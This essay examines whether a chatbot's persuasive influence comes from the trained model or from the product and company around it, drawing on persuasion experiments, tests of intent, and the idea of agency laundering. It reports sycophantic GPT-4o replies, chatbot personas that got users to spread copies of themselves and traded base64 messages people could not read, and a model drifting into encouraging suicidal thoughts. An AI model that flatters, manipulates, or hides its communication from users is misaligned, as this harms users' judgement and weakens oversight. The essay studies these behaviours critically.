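# Does a chatbot's persuasive power come from the language model or from the product built around it?

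## How a chatbot's reply is made, and what the dispute is about

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. A company builds a product around the weights, with an app, a memory and settings. People use these products for homework, computer code and advice, and the advice sometimes changes what they think or do. Writers on the subject disagree about where that influence comes from.

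In an invented case, a woman tells a chatbot that she is exhausted, that her manager ignores her, and that she wants to resign on Monday with no other job to go to. The reply begins: "That took courage to say. You've given this place four years, you have savings, and you're good at what you do. Trust yourself." A draft resignation letter follows. The reply is warm and confident in tone, and it doesn't mention that she might spend months without a salary. On Monday she resigns. The dispute is about whether the chatbot's power to persuade her came from the language model or from the product built around it.

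### The layers of a reply

The reply begins with pre-training, long before her message, when a developer trains the network to predict how books, news articles, code, forum threads and other documents continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting human text well requires some model of the people in it. To continue a story about a man who must write a reference for a rival, the network has to keep track of what he wants and what his rival does not know. Forum threads about hated jobs contain posts by kind friends, brisk career coaches and people who egg strangers on, and a network that predicts such threads well can write like any of them, or like a manipulator. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that novels and other training text contain examples of manipulation, often too subtle to filter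 out.

After pre-training alone, a network can already act as a rough assistant if someone formats its input as a dialogue. Post-training gives it a persona, the stable character and manner that users meet. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods as further training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from a reward model, and training against a written specification of good behaviour. To build a reward model, people compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer, and a second network learns to predict their choices. The developer then has the chatbot's network produce replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If the people who made the comparisons liked encouragement, a tired woman who wants to resign will get more encouragement. Warmth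 is sometimes a declared aim. In *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic acknowledges that it trains Claude to respond warmly.

When the woman opens the app, the model receives the company's system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before it receives her message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps place one at the start of every conversation, partly to supply current information and partly to encourage certain behaviours, such as factual and objective discussion. Anthropic revises this prompt periodically, but the revisions do not apply to other companies that use the model through its programming interface. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) describes Anthropic as the only major laboratory that publishes the system prompts for its chat products. With most other chatbots, therefore,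 an outsider cannot easily tell whether a warm sentence comes from the model's weights or from an instruction to be encouraging.

The product next adds whatever it has kept about her. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes two channels for this information, memory and custom instructions. In custom instructions, users state what ChatGPT should know about them and how it should answer. Since July 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes, Claude's memory has consisted of separate entries that the model reads and updates during conversations. The savings and the four years of service in the invented reply could have come from such a store, and would have reached the model as additional text, with no change to its weights.

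Users can also turn warmth up or down. OpenAI introduced controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI illustrates the warmer setting with a reply about job interviews that opens "You've got this." An "efficient" style gives shorter replies. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* adds that the new options probably work as an extension of custom instructions, which are text placed before the user's message. OpenAI warns that a saved memory or an instruction in the conversation can override the chosen style. The company still controls how fast the words appear, how long a reply may run, and whether the user gets a notification inviting them back.

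Her own words are the last part of the input, and they affect more than the topic of the reply. Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play several hundred roles, recorded their internal activity, and computed the direction that separates the default assistant from the other characters. They then tracked how conversations moved along that direction. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to the assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature pushed them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The woman's exhaustion is therefore one cause of the reply's tone.

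| Layer | Who controls it | Can it change without retraining? | Does it remain in a downloaded copy run on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The developer, through the choice of text | No | Yes |
| Post-training | The developer, and anyone who trains a downloaded copy further | No, though a prompt can mask it | Yes |
| System prompt | The company that deploys the model | Yes, by editing a text | No |
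| Memory and user profile | The company designs the store, the user supplies most of the content | Yes | No |
| Interface settings | The company sets the range, the user chooses within it | Yes | No |
| The user's words | The user | Yes | Yes, from whoever types |

### Why post-training is the disputed layer

Some developers, including Meta and Google, publish the weights of certain models. Anyone with a suitable computer can download such an open-weight model and run it without the company's system prompt, memory or app. The downloaded model still has the manner it learned in post-training.

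Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) show in *Open Character Training* that a chatbot's manner can be trained into the model's weights. They trained three small open-weight models to take on each of eleven personas, including a loving one that validates feelings and a sycophantic one that always agrees and excuses the user's mistakes. For each persona they wrote about ten statements in the first person. A teacher model answered a set of prompts with those statements included in its input, the small model answered the same prompts without them, and training pushed the small model towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. The small model then wrote 12,000 self-descriptions and conversations with itself, which were used in a last round of training. The resulting personas held up better against prompts designed to break them than personas set by a system prompt alone. The trained models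 are online, so someone who downloads the loving version and types that she wants to resign can expect a gentle, hopeful answer without any company's product around the model.

This manner can accurately be described as part of the model, where it sits, or as the work of the people who picked the conversations, paid the raters and wrote the specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. It treats the Model Spec as covering the model, and memory, custom instructions and monitoring as parts of the wider product. Yet it places warmth, directness and the avoidance of flattery with the model, even though the company's staff wrote them down as targets.

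It is harder to say how much of the result the company determines. Lu and colleagues compared Gemma 2 27B before and after post-training and found that the main directions along which personas differ were nearly identical. In pre-trained models, the assistant's direction already favoured consultants and coaches. This suggests that a company selects a character from those the model learned in pre-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that the assistant may therefore inherit values nobody intended from the many speakers it resembles. But deliberate training can evidently override much of what a model brings with it. In Maiya and colleagues' study, the average correlation between the three models' rankings of which traits to express was 0.44 before the researchers' training and 0.87 afterwards. OpenAI concedes that training also sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with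 the Model Spec. A company therefore does not fully control the results of post-training, and a finding about "the model" may reflect the company's choices, its accidents or the text of the internet.

### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Carroll and colleagues cite the researcher B. J. Fogg's definition of persuasion as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour without deception or coercion. A persuasion attempt is therefore a reply that argues for a position or uses persuasive techniques, whether or not it succeeds. A persuasive effect is the measured change in a person's belief or behaviour compared with a control group. The reply to the tired woman was an attempt, but a single case can't show whether it had an effect, because she might have resigned anyway.

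Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by deceit or by exploiting a weakness. Philosophers have no agreed definition, and Carroll and colleagues sort the proposed definitions by four factors: whether the system had an incentive to influence, whether it had an intent to, whether the influence was covert, and whether it did harm. They regard covertness as probably necessary, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. Manipulation does not require falsehood. For example, mentioning recent crashes that really happened may be enough to keep someone off a plane.

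Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user when the situation calls for correction or doubt. It can occur without any persuasive effect. If the woman had already made up her mind, "Trust yourself" did not change her opinion, but she missed an objection that a frank friend would have raised.

### How to measure a persuasive effect

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's.

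In an invented example, 200 people rate their agreement with the statement "Someone unhappy at work should resign even without another job". One hundred of them, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement, while the rest serve as a control group. Both groups average 40 at the start. Afterwards the treatment group averages 52 and the control group 43, so the effect is 52 − 43 = 9 percentage points. Comparing the treatment group only with its own starting point would give 12, but the control group rose by 3 without any persuasion, and because the groups were assigned at random, it is reasonable to assume that the treatment group would have done the same. Everyone may have shifted a little, or a few people a lot, so an effect of 9 points does not mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides.

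The same arithmetic can isolate the effect of one layer if everything else stays fixed. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they describe as equal in scale and different only in post-training. Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's methods, so it is an inference that nothing else differed. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive. Instructions also mattered. The effect was 10.6 points when models were told to supply facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible.

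Another result is hard to classify as the work of the model or the product. For each turn of a conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least twelve candidate replies, and a reward model trained on earlier conversations sent the one it predicted would persuade best. The effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. The researchers class this as post-training, but Llama's weights did not change. A separate component selected the replies, and a person who downloads Llama does not get that component, so by location it belongs with the product.

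### Three meanings of "independent"

Some writers claim that a language model influences people independently of the product. One version of this claim is causal and holds that the effect remains when the product choices are removed. An experimenter could test this by running downloaded weights with no system prompt, memory or settings. Llama's 6 points appear to pass this test, although the researchers had trained the model for conversation and instructed it to persuade. Anyone who counts post-training as a product choice would have to remove that too, leaving only the rough assistant that pre-training produces.

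The claim can also be purposive, meaning that the system pursues influence as a goal. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. An incentive in training does not by itself establish intent, because the system may never learn to act on it. Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility. If a developer post-trains a model for engagement, meaning how much and how often people use it, the model might learn to switch personas until one holds the user's attention, even though no persona has that aim.

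The claim can also mean that the system, rather than a person, is responsible for what happened. This does not follow from either of the other two meanings. A pamphlet may keep converting readers after its publisher has closed, but nobody concludes that the pamphlet wants converts or is responsible for them. Carroll and colleagues are willing to speak of a system's intent, but they insist that its designers remain responsible for its safety.

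There are three main positions in this dispute. The first is that the trained model itself influences people, because its persuasive style stays in the weights whoever deploys them. The second attributes the influence to the companies, which choose a pleasing style, amplify it through the product and profit when users return. The third is that nobody designed the style, and that it arises because training on human approval favours replies that please, sometimes more than the company wanted, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

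## The view that the model is an influence in its own right

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is one of the best-known people to argue that AI influences people in its own right. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 he said, according to Tubescript's transcript, that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent." By an agent he means something that learns, changes and makes decisions by itself. In a comparison quoted in The News' *When AI decides* (2026), he said that a person chooses whether to use a knife to cut salad or to kill someone, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself".

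Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026) summarizes a talk in which Harari worries mostly about language. He warns that AI can persuade and deceive at scale, especially in fields where power depends on language, such as law, religion, politics and finance. He adds that if AI becomes better than people at producing stories and arguments, it could reshape the shared language on which institutions and trust depend.

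A chatbot does not learn and change by itself in the way his definition suggests, because neither conversations nor stored memories alter its weights. His point about decisions is stronger, because no employee chooses the chatbot's replies.

### The argument step by step

When a political party prints a leaflet, someone has chosen every sentence and can explain why. Nobody at a chatbot company wrote or read "Trust yourself" before the chatbot sent it to the tired woman who wanted to resign. The company shaped the reply only in advance and in general terms, through training and standing instructions. It still had a part in the reply, because it chose the system that produced it.

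Developers also do not fully foresee the manner a model will acquire in training. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could learn to manipulate people against its designers' wishes, either by imitating manipulative text or because its training rewards approval, clicks or watch time, which manipulation can raise. They cite the suggestion that chatbots often sound authoritative when they are wrong because raters approve of an authoritative tone. OpenAI, for example, released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but soon rejected that manner.

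The last step is that a chatbot adapts to each user, as a salesman does, but reaches millions of people instead of a few dozen a day. A broadcaster also reaches millions, but with a single script. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million and estimates that GPT-4o held about 15.8 billion conversations between 1 April and 7 August 2025, assuming that each user started one conversation a day and that GPT-4o handled 65% of them.

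Together, these steps make a good case that the trained model has effects that nobody designed or fully foresaw. They do not show that the model pursues influence as a goal. People who hold this view need evidence of a system steering people towards something, and Lopez's essay is a detailed attempt to find it.

### Personas that spread

Lopez searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. She found a recurring pattern in which a chatbot persona convinced its user to do things that promoted the persona's apparent interests, including creating more such personas. She calls them Spiral Personas because spirals are a major theme in their writing.

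In the typical case, a user reported in April 2025 that their ChatGPT had "awakened". In May the user posted a manifesto on the persona's behalf, and the two began to present themselves as a pair. By June they had a project. Some pairs circulated "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", files detailed enough to restore a particular persona later. Other projects included new online forums, campaigns for AI rights, and manifestos that some pairs hoped would end up in the training data of future models. By July some accounts posted almost nothing but AI-written text, including long exchanges between two personas. One exchange switched to base64, an encoding people can't read at sight, and Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were passing on.

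She calls most of these relationships parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced their users' false beliefs. Biological parasites need no intentions, though, so she considers two explanations. The models may have stumbled on a set of ideas that perpetuates itself, helped by users who wanted to see something remarkable and show it off. Or the personas may have acted deliberately. She sees some evidence for deliberate action in the fact that people with very different interests wrote about the same themes. They apparently hadn't copied one another, since some were upset to find "their" insights elsewhere. Still, she thinks the behaviour was mostly unplanned. The essay is therefore better evidence that a model can change people's conduct than that it intends to.

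One reader of the essay objected in a comment to the comparison with parasites. The reader likened it to describing Christianity as a strange text that infects hosts and makes them build large halls, without mentioning what Christians believe. People who think a sentient being is in trouble will naturally post odd messages to help it, the reader argued, and this is misguided altruism. Lopez replied that the users' motives are irrelevant, because an ant infected with a parasitic fungus might also feel happy and want to share the feeling. She added that the chatbots had fed the users' self-importance. The reader is right that the users' beliefs explain their behaviour. But in many of these cases the chatbot itself was the source of the claim that it was sentient, so the objection describes how the influence worked without showing that it came from somewhere else. The objection is stronger where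 the user began with a seed prompt and so asked for such a persona.

The evidence has other weaknesses. People who post about an awakened chatbot are not a representative sample, and the essay doesn't count the users who had similar conversations and were unaffected. It is also hard to tell whether the initiative comes from the persona or from the user who pastes in its text. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, says that talk of parasites has so far been fairly descriptive and asks what the idea predicts.

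### Why the cases clustered on one model

On Lopez's evidence, the episode resembles a fault in one company's product more than the emergence of a new kind of agent. If personas with aims of their own arose wherever language models run, the cases should have been spread across many chatbots, but she traced the vast majority to GPT-4o. OpenAI had released that model in May 2024, yet she found almost no cases before January 2025, then a few, then a surge at the start of April. She mainly suspects an update of 27 March. Many users credited a feature released on 10 April that let ChatGPT draw on past conversations, but the surge had already begun. The phenomenon subsided in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for a few days, then restored it after users campaigned for its return.

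Defenders of the first position have two replies. One is that the clustering suggests the weights were responsible. GPT-5 ran in the same ChatGPT app, and people in these communities complained that it was less "emergent". If the app had been responsible, changing the model inside it should have made little difference. The comparison is loose because it relies on complaints rather than measurements, and OpenAI may also have changed the system prompt. Seeds still worked on GPT-5 in about half of Lopez's few trials, which suggests that GPT-4o differed mainly in producing such personas without being asked.

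The other reply is that the personas could continue outside the chatbot where they began. Most large models could sustain a persona once it existed, and users moved theirs to other companies' chatbots, often at the persona's suggestion. One unusual case seems to have involved only DeepSeek. So OpenAI's app was not needed to keep a persona going, although OpenAI's update may well have been needed to start most of them. The clustering is therefore evidence against the idea that agents arise by themselves, but much weaker evidence against the idea that trained weights influence people.

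### What a goal of influence could mean for software

Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation by four factors, which make the idea of a goal more specific. The first is incentive. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's decision, through things in the world, to the reward. If one path runs through the user's mood, the system has an incentive to affect that mood.

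The second factor, intent, distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident. Without it, a definition would also cover a system that tried a harmful tactic once while exploring at random. Covertness is a matter of degree, and it is unclear whether it requires people to be unaware of a system's methods, its training or its presence. Assessing harm requires comparing how the person fared with how they would have fared otherwise. People change even without the system's influence, often for the better, and someone has to judge which changes are bad.

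Intent is the hardest of these to measure because nobody can simply read a model's plans from its weights. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test based on behaviour. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, since he would not have lit the fire if the money had been coming anyway, but he did not intend to destroy the car, since he would have lit the fire even if the car was certain to be destroyed anyway.

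In simplified notation, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, U the agent's payoff and Y the outcome in question. The agent intends Y if, for some alternative,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held as it would be under π]

where E is the expected value. A further condition says that no smaller set of outcomes, and no narrower set of circumstances, would make the inequality true. This keeps out side effects, such as the newsletter that arrives after a donation to charity.

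An observer usually doesn't know a system's payoff, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that meets two conditions. The system must always choose what maximises its payoff, however the situation changes, and it must prefer its policy to an alternative only when its policy has a strictly higher payoff. They think GPT-4 approximately meets these conditions, which is debatable.

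They then tried the test on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that it had intended the user to seek help. In another trial, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It kept hinting when the user said "apple" but stopped when the user said "banana".

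A third trial exposed a limit of the method, which is that a sentence meant to fix one outcome can also change other things. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or may have led GPT-4 to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

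### Does a flattering chatbot aim to keep its user?

Suppose that the chatbot which encouraged the tired woman can either flatter users or be frank with them, and that 80% of users return the next day if flattered, against 60% if not. In one version of the system, the payoff is 1 when a user returns and 0 otherwise, so flattery yields an average of 0.8. If 80% of users returned either way, frankness would also yield 0.8. Flattery would then have no advantage, which means that the system flatters in order to bring users back.

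In another version, the payoff depends only on how much people approve of the reply, and is 0.9 for flattery and 0.7 for frankness. Guaranteeing that users return would leave the payoff for frankness at 0.7, still below the 0.9 for flattery, so the returning users are a side effect. A company that looked only at its return figures could not tell these systems apart.

An experimenter could test these explanations by sending the woman's message many times, sometimes adding a sentence that settles whether she will come back. She might say that she has to use the chatbot every day for a study, or that she is closing her account tonight whatever it says. If the flattery fades in both cases, that is some evidence that it was meant to keep her coming back. If it continues unchanged, habit or another aim, such as approval, is the better explanation. An irrelevant sentence of the same length would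 serve as a control, like the word "apple" in the banana trial. The added sentence should not say that flattery puts her off, because the chatbot might become frank simply by treating that as an instruction.

A chatbot that changed its tactics according to what kept each user talking would be stronger evidence. If it praised one user, provoked another and left a story unfinished for a third, habit would be a poor explanation. Marks and colleagues describe a scenario of this type, in which a model switches personas to hold attention. Other experiments measure a different behavior, arguing for a position that nobody raised.

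The incentive depends on how the developer trained the system. If raters compared single replies, the reward depended on their approval and need not have depended on whether users came back the next day. Training on return visits would create an incentive to keep users, but the system might still learn something else. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level. By the behavioural test, it did not intend to get the coin, although getting the coin was the object of the game. A chatbot rewarded for approval may likewise have learned to flatter without learning to seek approval or keep users.

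The influence may also be covert, because the woman can see that the reply is kind but may not know that the chatbot is equally kind to everybody. The reader who objected to Lopez's essay similarly argued that flattery appeals more to people who don't know this. The harm depends on what a frank reply would have led the woman to do.

### The weights, the conversation or the character

If there is an intention to influence, something must have it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that people talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition: a system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not the system has a mind. Chalmers admits that such states are easy to attribute, since even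 a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cross the flat. A quasi-desire to keep the user would be similarly easy to attribute, so it would prove little.

Congdon also describes the candidates Chalmers considers for what a user is talking to. Chalmers rejects the weights because they are only numbers and do nothing until a computer runs them. He rejects a particular computer because it serves many conversations at once and a conversation can move between computers. He also rejects a running copy of one model, because a company can switch models partway through a conversation without the user losing the partner they were talking to. He settles on the thread, a series of computations in which each receives the conversation so far.

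This answer is hard to reconcile with the argument from scale. A thread talks to one person and ends with the conversation, so 190 million users a day means at least 190 million persuaders. Only the weights, or a persona that appears in many conversations, could be a single influence on all those users. Lopez argues that the persona is the agent and the model is largely its substrate, since a persona can continue on another company's model. But on that view, it is not quite accurate to call the model the influence.

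Others doubt that the character exists. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the lasting companion an illusion, because one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from Virginia, with only the written record connecting them. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) takes Birch as its main opponent. It argues that the character arises between the user and the model, as each predicts the other, and so can survive a change of machine.

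Keeling and Street compare this with two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. Treating the queen and the bard as having minds helps to predict the game, but the players' minds explain it more simply, so the characters have no minds of their own. Keeling and Street argue that no explanation of this simpler kind works for a chatbot. Their argument relies on the disputed theory that a thing has mental states if attributing them is the efficient way to predict its behaviour, and they claim only that their conclusion is plausible. Their account also makes the user a joint author of the character. If they are right, the tired woman helped to create whatever persuaded her, and "in its own right" is too strong.

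If the claim is that the model causes persuasion, "the model" is best understood as the weights, because an experimenter can hold them fixed, copy them or replace them. A purpose, if there is one, is easier to attribute to a single conversation or to the character the model plays. Writers who describe one agent with both a vast audience and a plan for each listener are combining features of different things.

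### Can a played character have aims?

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan gives the main reason for doubt. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he argues that a simple chatbot may not literally have beliefs, but that it is useful to think of it as playing the part of something that does. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests how this could work. A model trained on documents by many people starts with no fixed beliefs or desires, and the text so far narrows down which ones a hypothetical author of that text would have. A chatbot that begs its user to stay may just be continuing the text as a lonely character would, without wanting the user to stay.

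Congdon adds that telling the model to play a villain can instantly reverse its apparent beliefs, so he sees little use in calling them a psychological state. The personas that Maiya and colleagues trained into the weights were harder to dislodge than prompted ones, so this instability depends partly on training. Congdon accepts that some preferences, such as Claude's support for animal welfare, persist across conversations, but he thinks they are few.

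A bolder reply is that having an intention is nothing more than behaving in ways that an intention best explains. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) considers a model that makes up the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. The easiest way to explain what the model writes, and to predict how it would answer further questions about Starlight, is to suppose that it intends the name to refer to Robespierre. On this view, that is evidence that the model has intentions. According to Chalmers, most philosophers do not hold this view.

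The objection matters little for the causal claim, since an encouraging reply can lead someone to resign whether or not a character "meant" it. It does matter for the purposive claim, but Shanahan allows that it could weaken. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he notes that a simple chatbot cannot go and check whether a pot is full of water, and that caution about the word "belief" becomes less necessary as systems gain abilities. In the earlier paper, he suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might one day justify talk of a system's needs and desires. Companies have since added memory, but in the product layer, so if a character acquired lasting aims this way, they would come from the product as well as the model.

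## The view that the influence belongs to the product and its maker

If a chatbot's aims come from outside it, its influence may belong to the people who supplied them. Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, reached that conclusion about much simpler machines. He holds that persuasion requires an intention to affect what people think, feel or do. A rainstorm may cause people to buy umbrellas, but it doesn't persuade them, because it has no intentions. If an umbrella manufacturer could make it rain, the rain might count as a persuasive tactic. In Fogg's view, machines have no intentions either, so a computer is persuasive only when it inherits an intent to affect someone's attitudes or behaviour from the people who create, distribute or adopt it.

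Fogg calls the intent endogenous when it comes from the designer or producer, as with a video game whose makers want children to develop good health habits. It is exogenous when one person gives a machine to another to change them. His example is a mother who gives her son a Palm Pilot, a pocket computer, hoping he will become more organised. It is autogenous when people adopt a machine, such as a calorie counter, to change themselves.

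All three kinds of intent can apply to a chatbot. The intent is endogenous when a developer post-trains a model to encourage people. It is exogenous when an employer gives its staff a wellbeing chatbot with a system prompt telling it to talk them out of resigning. It is autogenous when a man picks ChatGPT's warmer style because he wants encouragement while he quits smoking. Fogg accepts that the categories overlap. In the invented case of the tired woman, the developer may have wanted a warm assistant and she may have wanted encouragement, but neither necessarily intended her to resign.

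Fogg's theory also applies to the dispute over post-training. He says that when designers intend to persuade, they embed their techniques in the technology, whereas the other two kinds of intent rely heavily on external factors. So if a developer wanted a model to have a persuasive manner, we would expect to find it in the weights, and finding it there doesn't make the model independent of the developer. But Fogg warns that observers can see intent where there is none, or miss it where it exists.

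### Purposes supplied from outside

Rehak (2025) applies a similar argument to current AI in *AI Narrative Breakdown*. He says agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically.

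ChatGPT may look like a counterexample, because it can give different answers to the same question. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it can pick one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "My advice is to" the model gives "wait" 55% and "resign" 45%. Software that always picked the most likely word would write "wait" every time, while software that picks at random would write "resign" in about 45 out of 100 conversations. Rehak attributes this variation to the developers, who chose to build the randomness in. This is correct but incomplete, because the 45% came from training and no one at the company picked that number.

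Rehak also says that when a system fails to do its job, manufacturers and operators modify it as they would any other tool. For example, OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update rather than trying to reason with the model.

His main concern is who gets the blame. He thinks that talk of AI agents diverts attention from the companies and public authorities that build, buy and deploy these systems for their own purposes. He objects similarly to the claim that AI takes people's jobs, because executives decide to cut them. He also argues that a chatbot cannot lie, because lying requires knowing the truth. In his view, complaints about a false statement should go to the company that runs the chatbot, which has interests and may know the truth. On this view, the manufacturer, seller and owner of Harari's knife that decides by itself could still be blamed for what it does.

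Rehak's account of the technology is less convincing than his conclusion about responsibility. He says AI systems lack even the internal state that strategic manipulation would require, but Lu and colleagues measured internal activity in language models that shifted as conversations became emotional. Deterministic behaviour doesn't clearly rule out agency either, since many philosophers think people could be deterministic and still act. But his conclusion doesn't depend on these claims. He says AI raises questions that are not fundamentally different from those raised when organisations began to use cement, differential equations or sniffer dogs. A police force is responsible for a search even though its sniffer dog perceives its surroundings and wants things.

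### Agency laundering

Companies can also divert blame themselves. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe how someone can obscure their responsibility by giving a technology or process a part in a decision and then letting it deflect demands for an explanation. They call this agency laundering, after money laundering, in which criminals mix illicit cash with legitimate income.

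Their simplest case involves no computer. The chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it, but she wants to avoid angering the colleagues who teach it. She gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows want the subject gone. When the teachers protest, she tells them that the committee decided. They wanted her reasons, but she has only described a procedure. If she had set up the committee because she believed the department should be run democratically, she would have owed them an explanation only of that choice, even if she could have guessed the result.

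The case for this view rests on an account of moral responsibility. To be responsible for an outcome, a person must have a relevant duty, must have helped cause it, and must have been able to act responsibly, which includes having access to the relevant information. Someone who meets these conditions owes other people an explanation of their reasons.

A chatbot company could do much the same as the chair. In the earlier invented example, 80% of users returned the next day to a flattering chatbot and 60% to a frank one. Suppose a company tries both versions, sees these figures and releases the flattering one. The tired woman resigns, spends months without a salary and complains. The company answers that the AI generated the advice by itself and that nobody intended it to tell people to leave their jobs.

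Rubel and colleagues set five conditions for agency laundering, and the company meets all of them:

1. It is morally responsible for the matter in question, because it runs the service and decides how the chatbot should treat users.
2. It gives something else a causal part, since the model wrote the reply.
3. It credits the model with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, for example by advertising it as a thoughtful adviser.
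4. It thereby obscures its own causal part, because "the AI generated it" leaves out the trial and the release.
5. As a result, it fails to give a proper account of what happened. The woman wants to know why the chatbot encouraged her, and an honest answer would mention the 80% and the 60%.

The company's statement may be true. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target antisemitic audiences and suggested further categories to enlarge them. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said that the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues do not doubt this, but they still call it laundering, because Facebook had built the system, saved money on staff who might have supervised it, and profited from the advertising. They add that Facebook's promise to address the problem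 showed that the problem was within its control.

Ward and colleagues devised a test of intention for software that can also be applied to the chatbot company. Would the company still have released the flattering version if users had been certain to return at the same rate whichever version they used? If not, it released that version to bring people back, whether or not the model had that aim.

A company can exploit people without laundering its agency. Uber's app reminds drivers that they are close to an earnings goal and offers them the next ride before the current one ends. Some critics call this manipulative, but Rubel and colleagues find no laundering in it, because Uber openly described these features as ways to get people to drive. They do find it in Uber's predictions of high "surge" fares. The predictions attract drivers, which makes the high fares less likely, and Uber then says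 that the market set the price. By this standard, a chatbot company that admitted it kept the flattering version because more people came back would not be laundering its agency, although the woman would have at least as much reason to complain. The concept also assumes that the company is responsible, so it can't be used to convince someone who denies that.

### What a company gains from a pleasing style

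Companies also have a financial reason to want a pleasing style. Fogg told MIT Technology Review (2010) that, whatever the business model, "you have to be able to influence behavior to succeed". One of his examples was a pill-bottle cap that uses increasingly insistent lights and music to remind patients to take their medicine. He said that such caps raised compliance from 50% to between 80% and 90%, which is good for both the patient and the manufacturer. In the 1998 paper he analysed a slot machine that uses animation and narration to make gambling more compelling. The manufacturer and the casino gain from this, while the gambler loses money and time.

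Critics of companion chatbots, which companies sell mainly for humanlike conversation, think they resemble slot machines. Center for Humane Technology's *Echo Chambers of One* describes them as products "engineered to hold your attention and keep you coming back". In another article, the center says its researchers saw companions return to the subject of suicide unprompted, and it blames design for such outcomes. Luria, in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, argues that people need AI to be a transparent tool, and that a chatbot posing as a friend is a "dark pattern", a design that tricks or pressures people into doing what suits the company. Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (August 2026) introduced a discussion with Luria and Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School about the dark patterns users meet when they try to end a conversation. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit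 Companionship* (2026) calls AI companions "unsafe and defective" products, especially for children and adolescents. This view has also reached legislators. In Virginia, the *Supplementary Report* (2026) on AI chatbots recommends laws that target design features rather than content.

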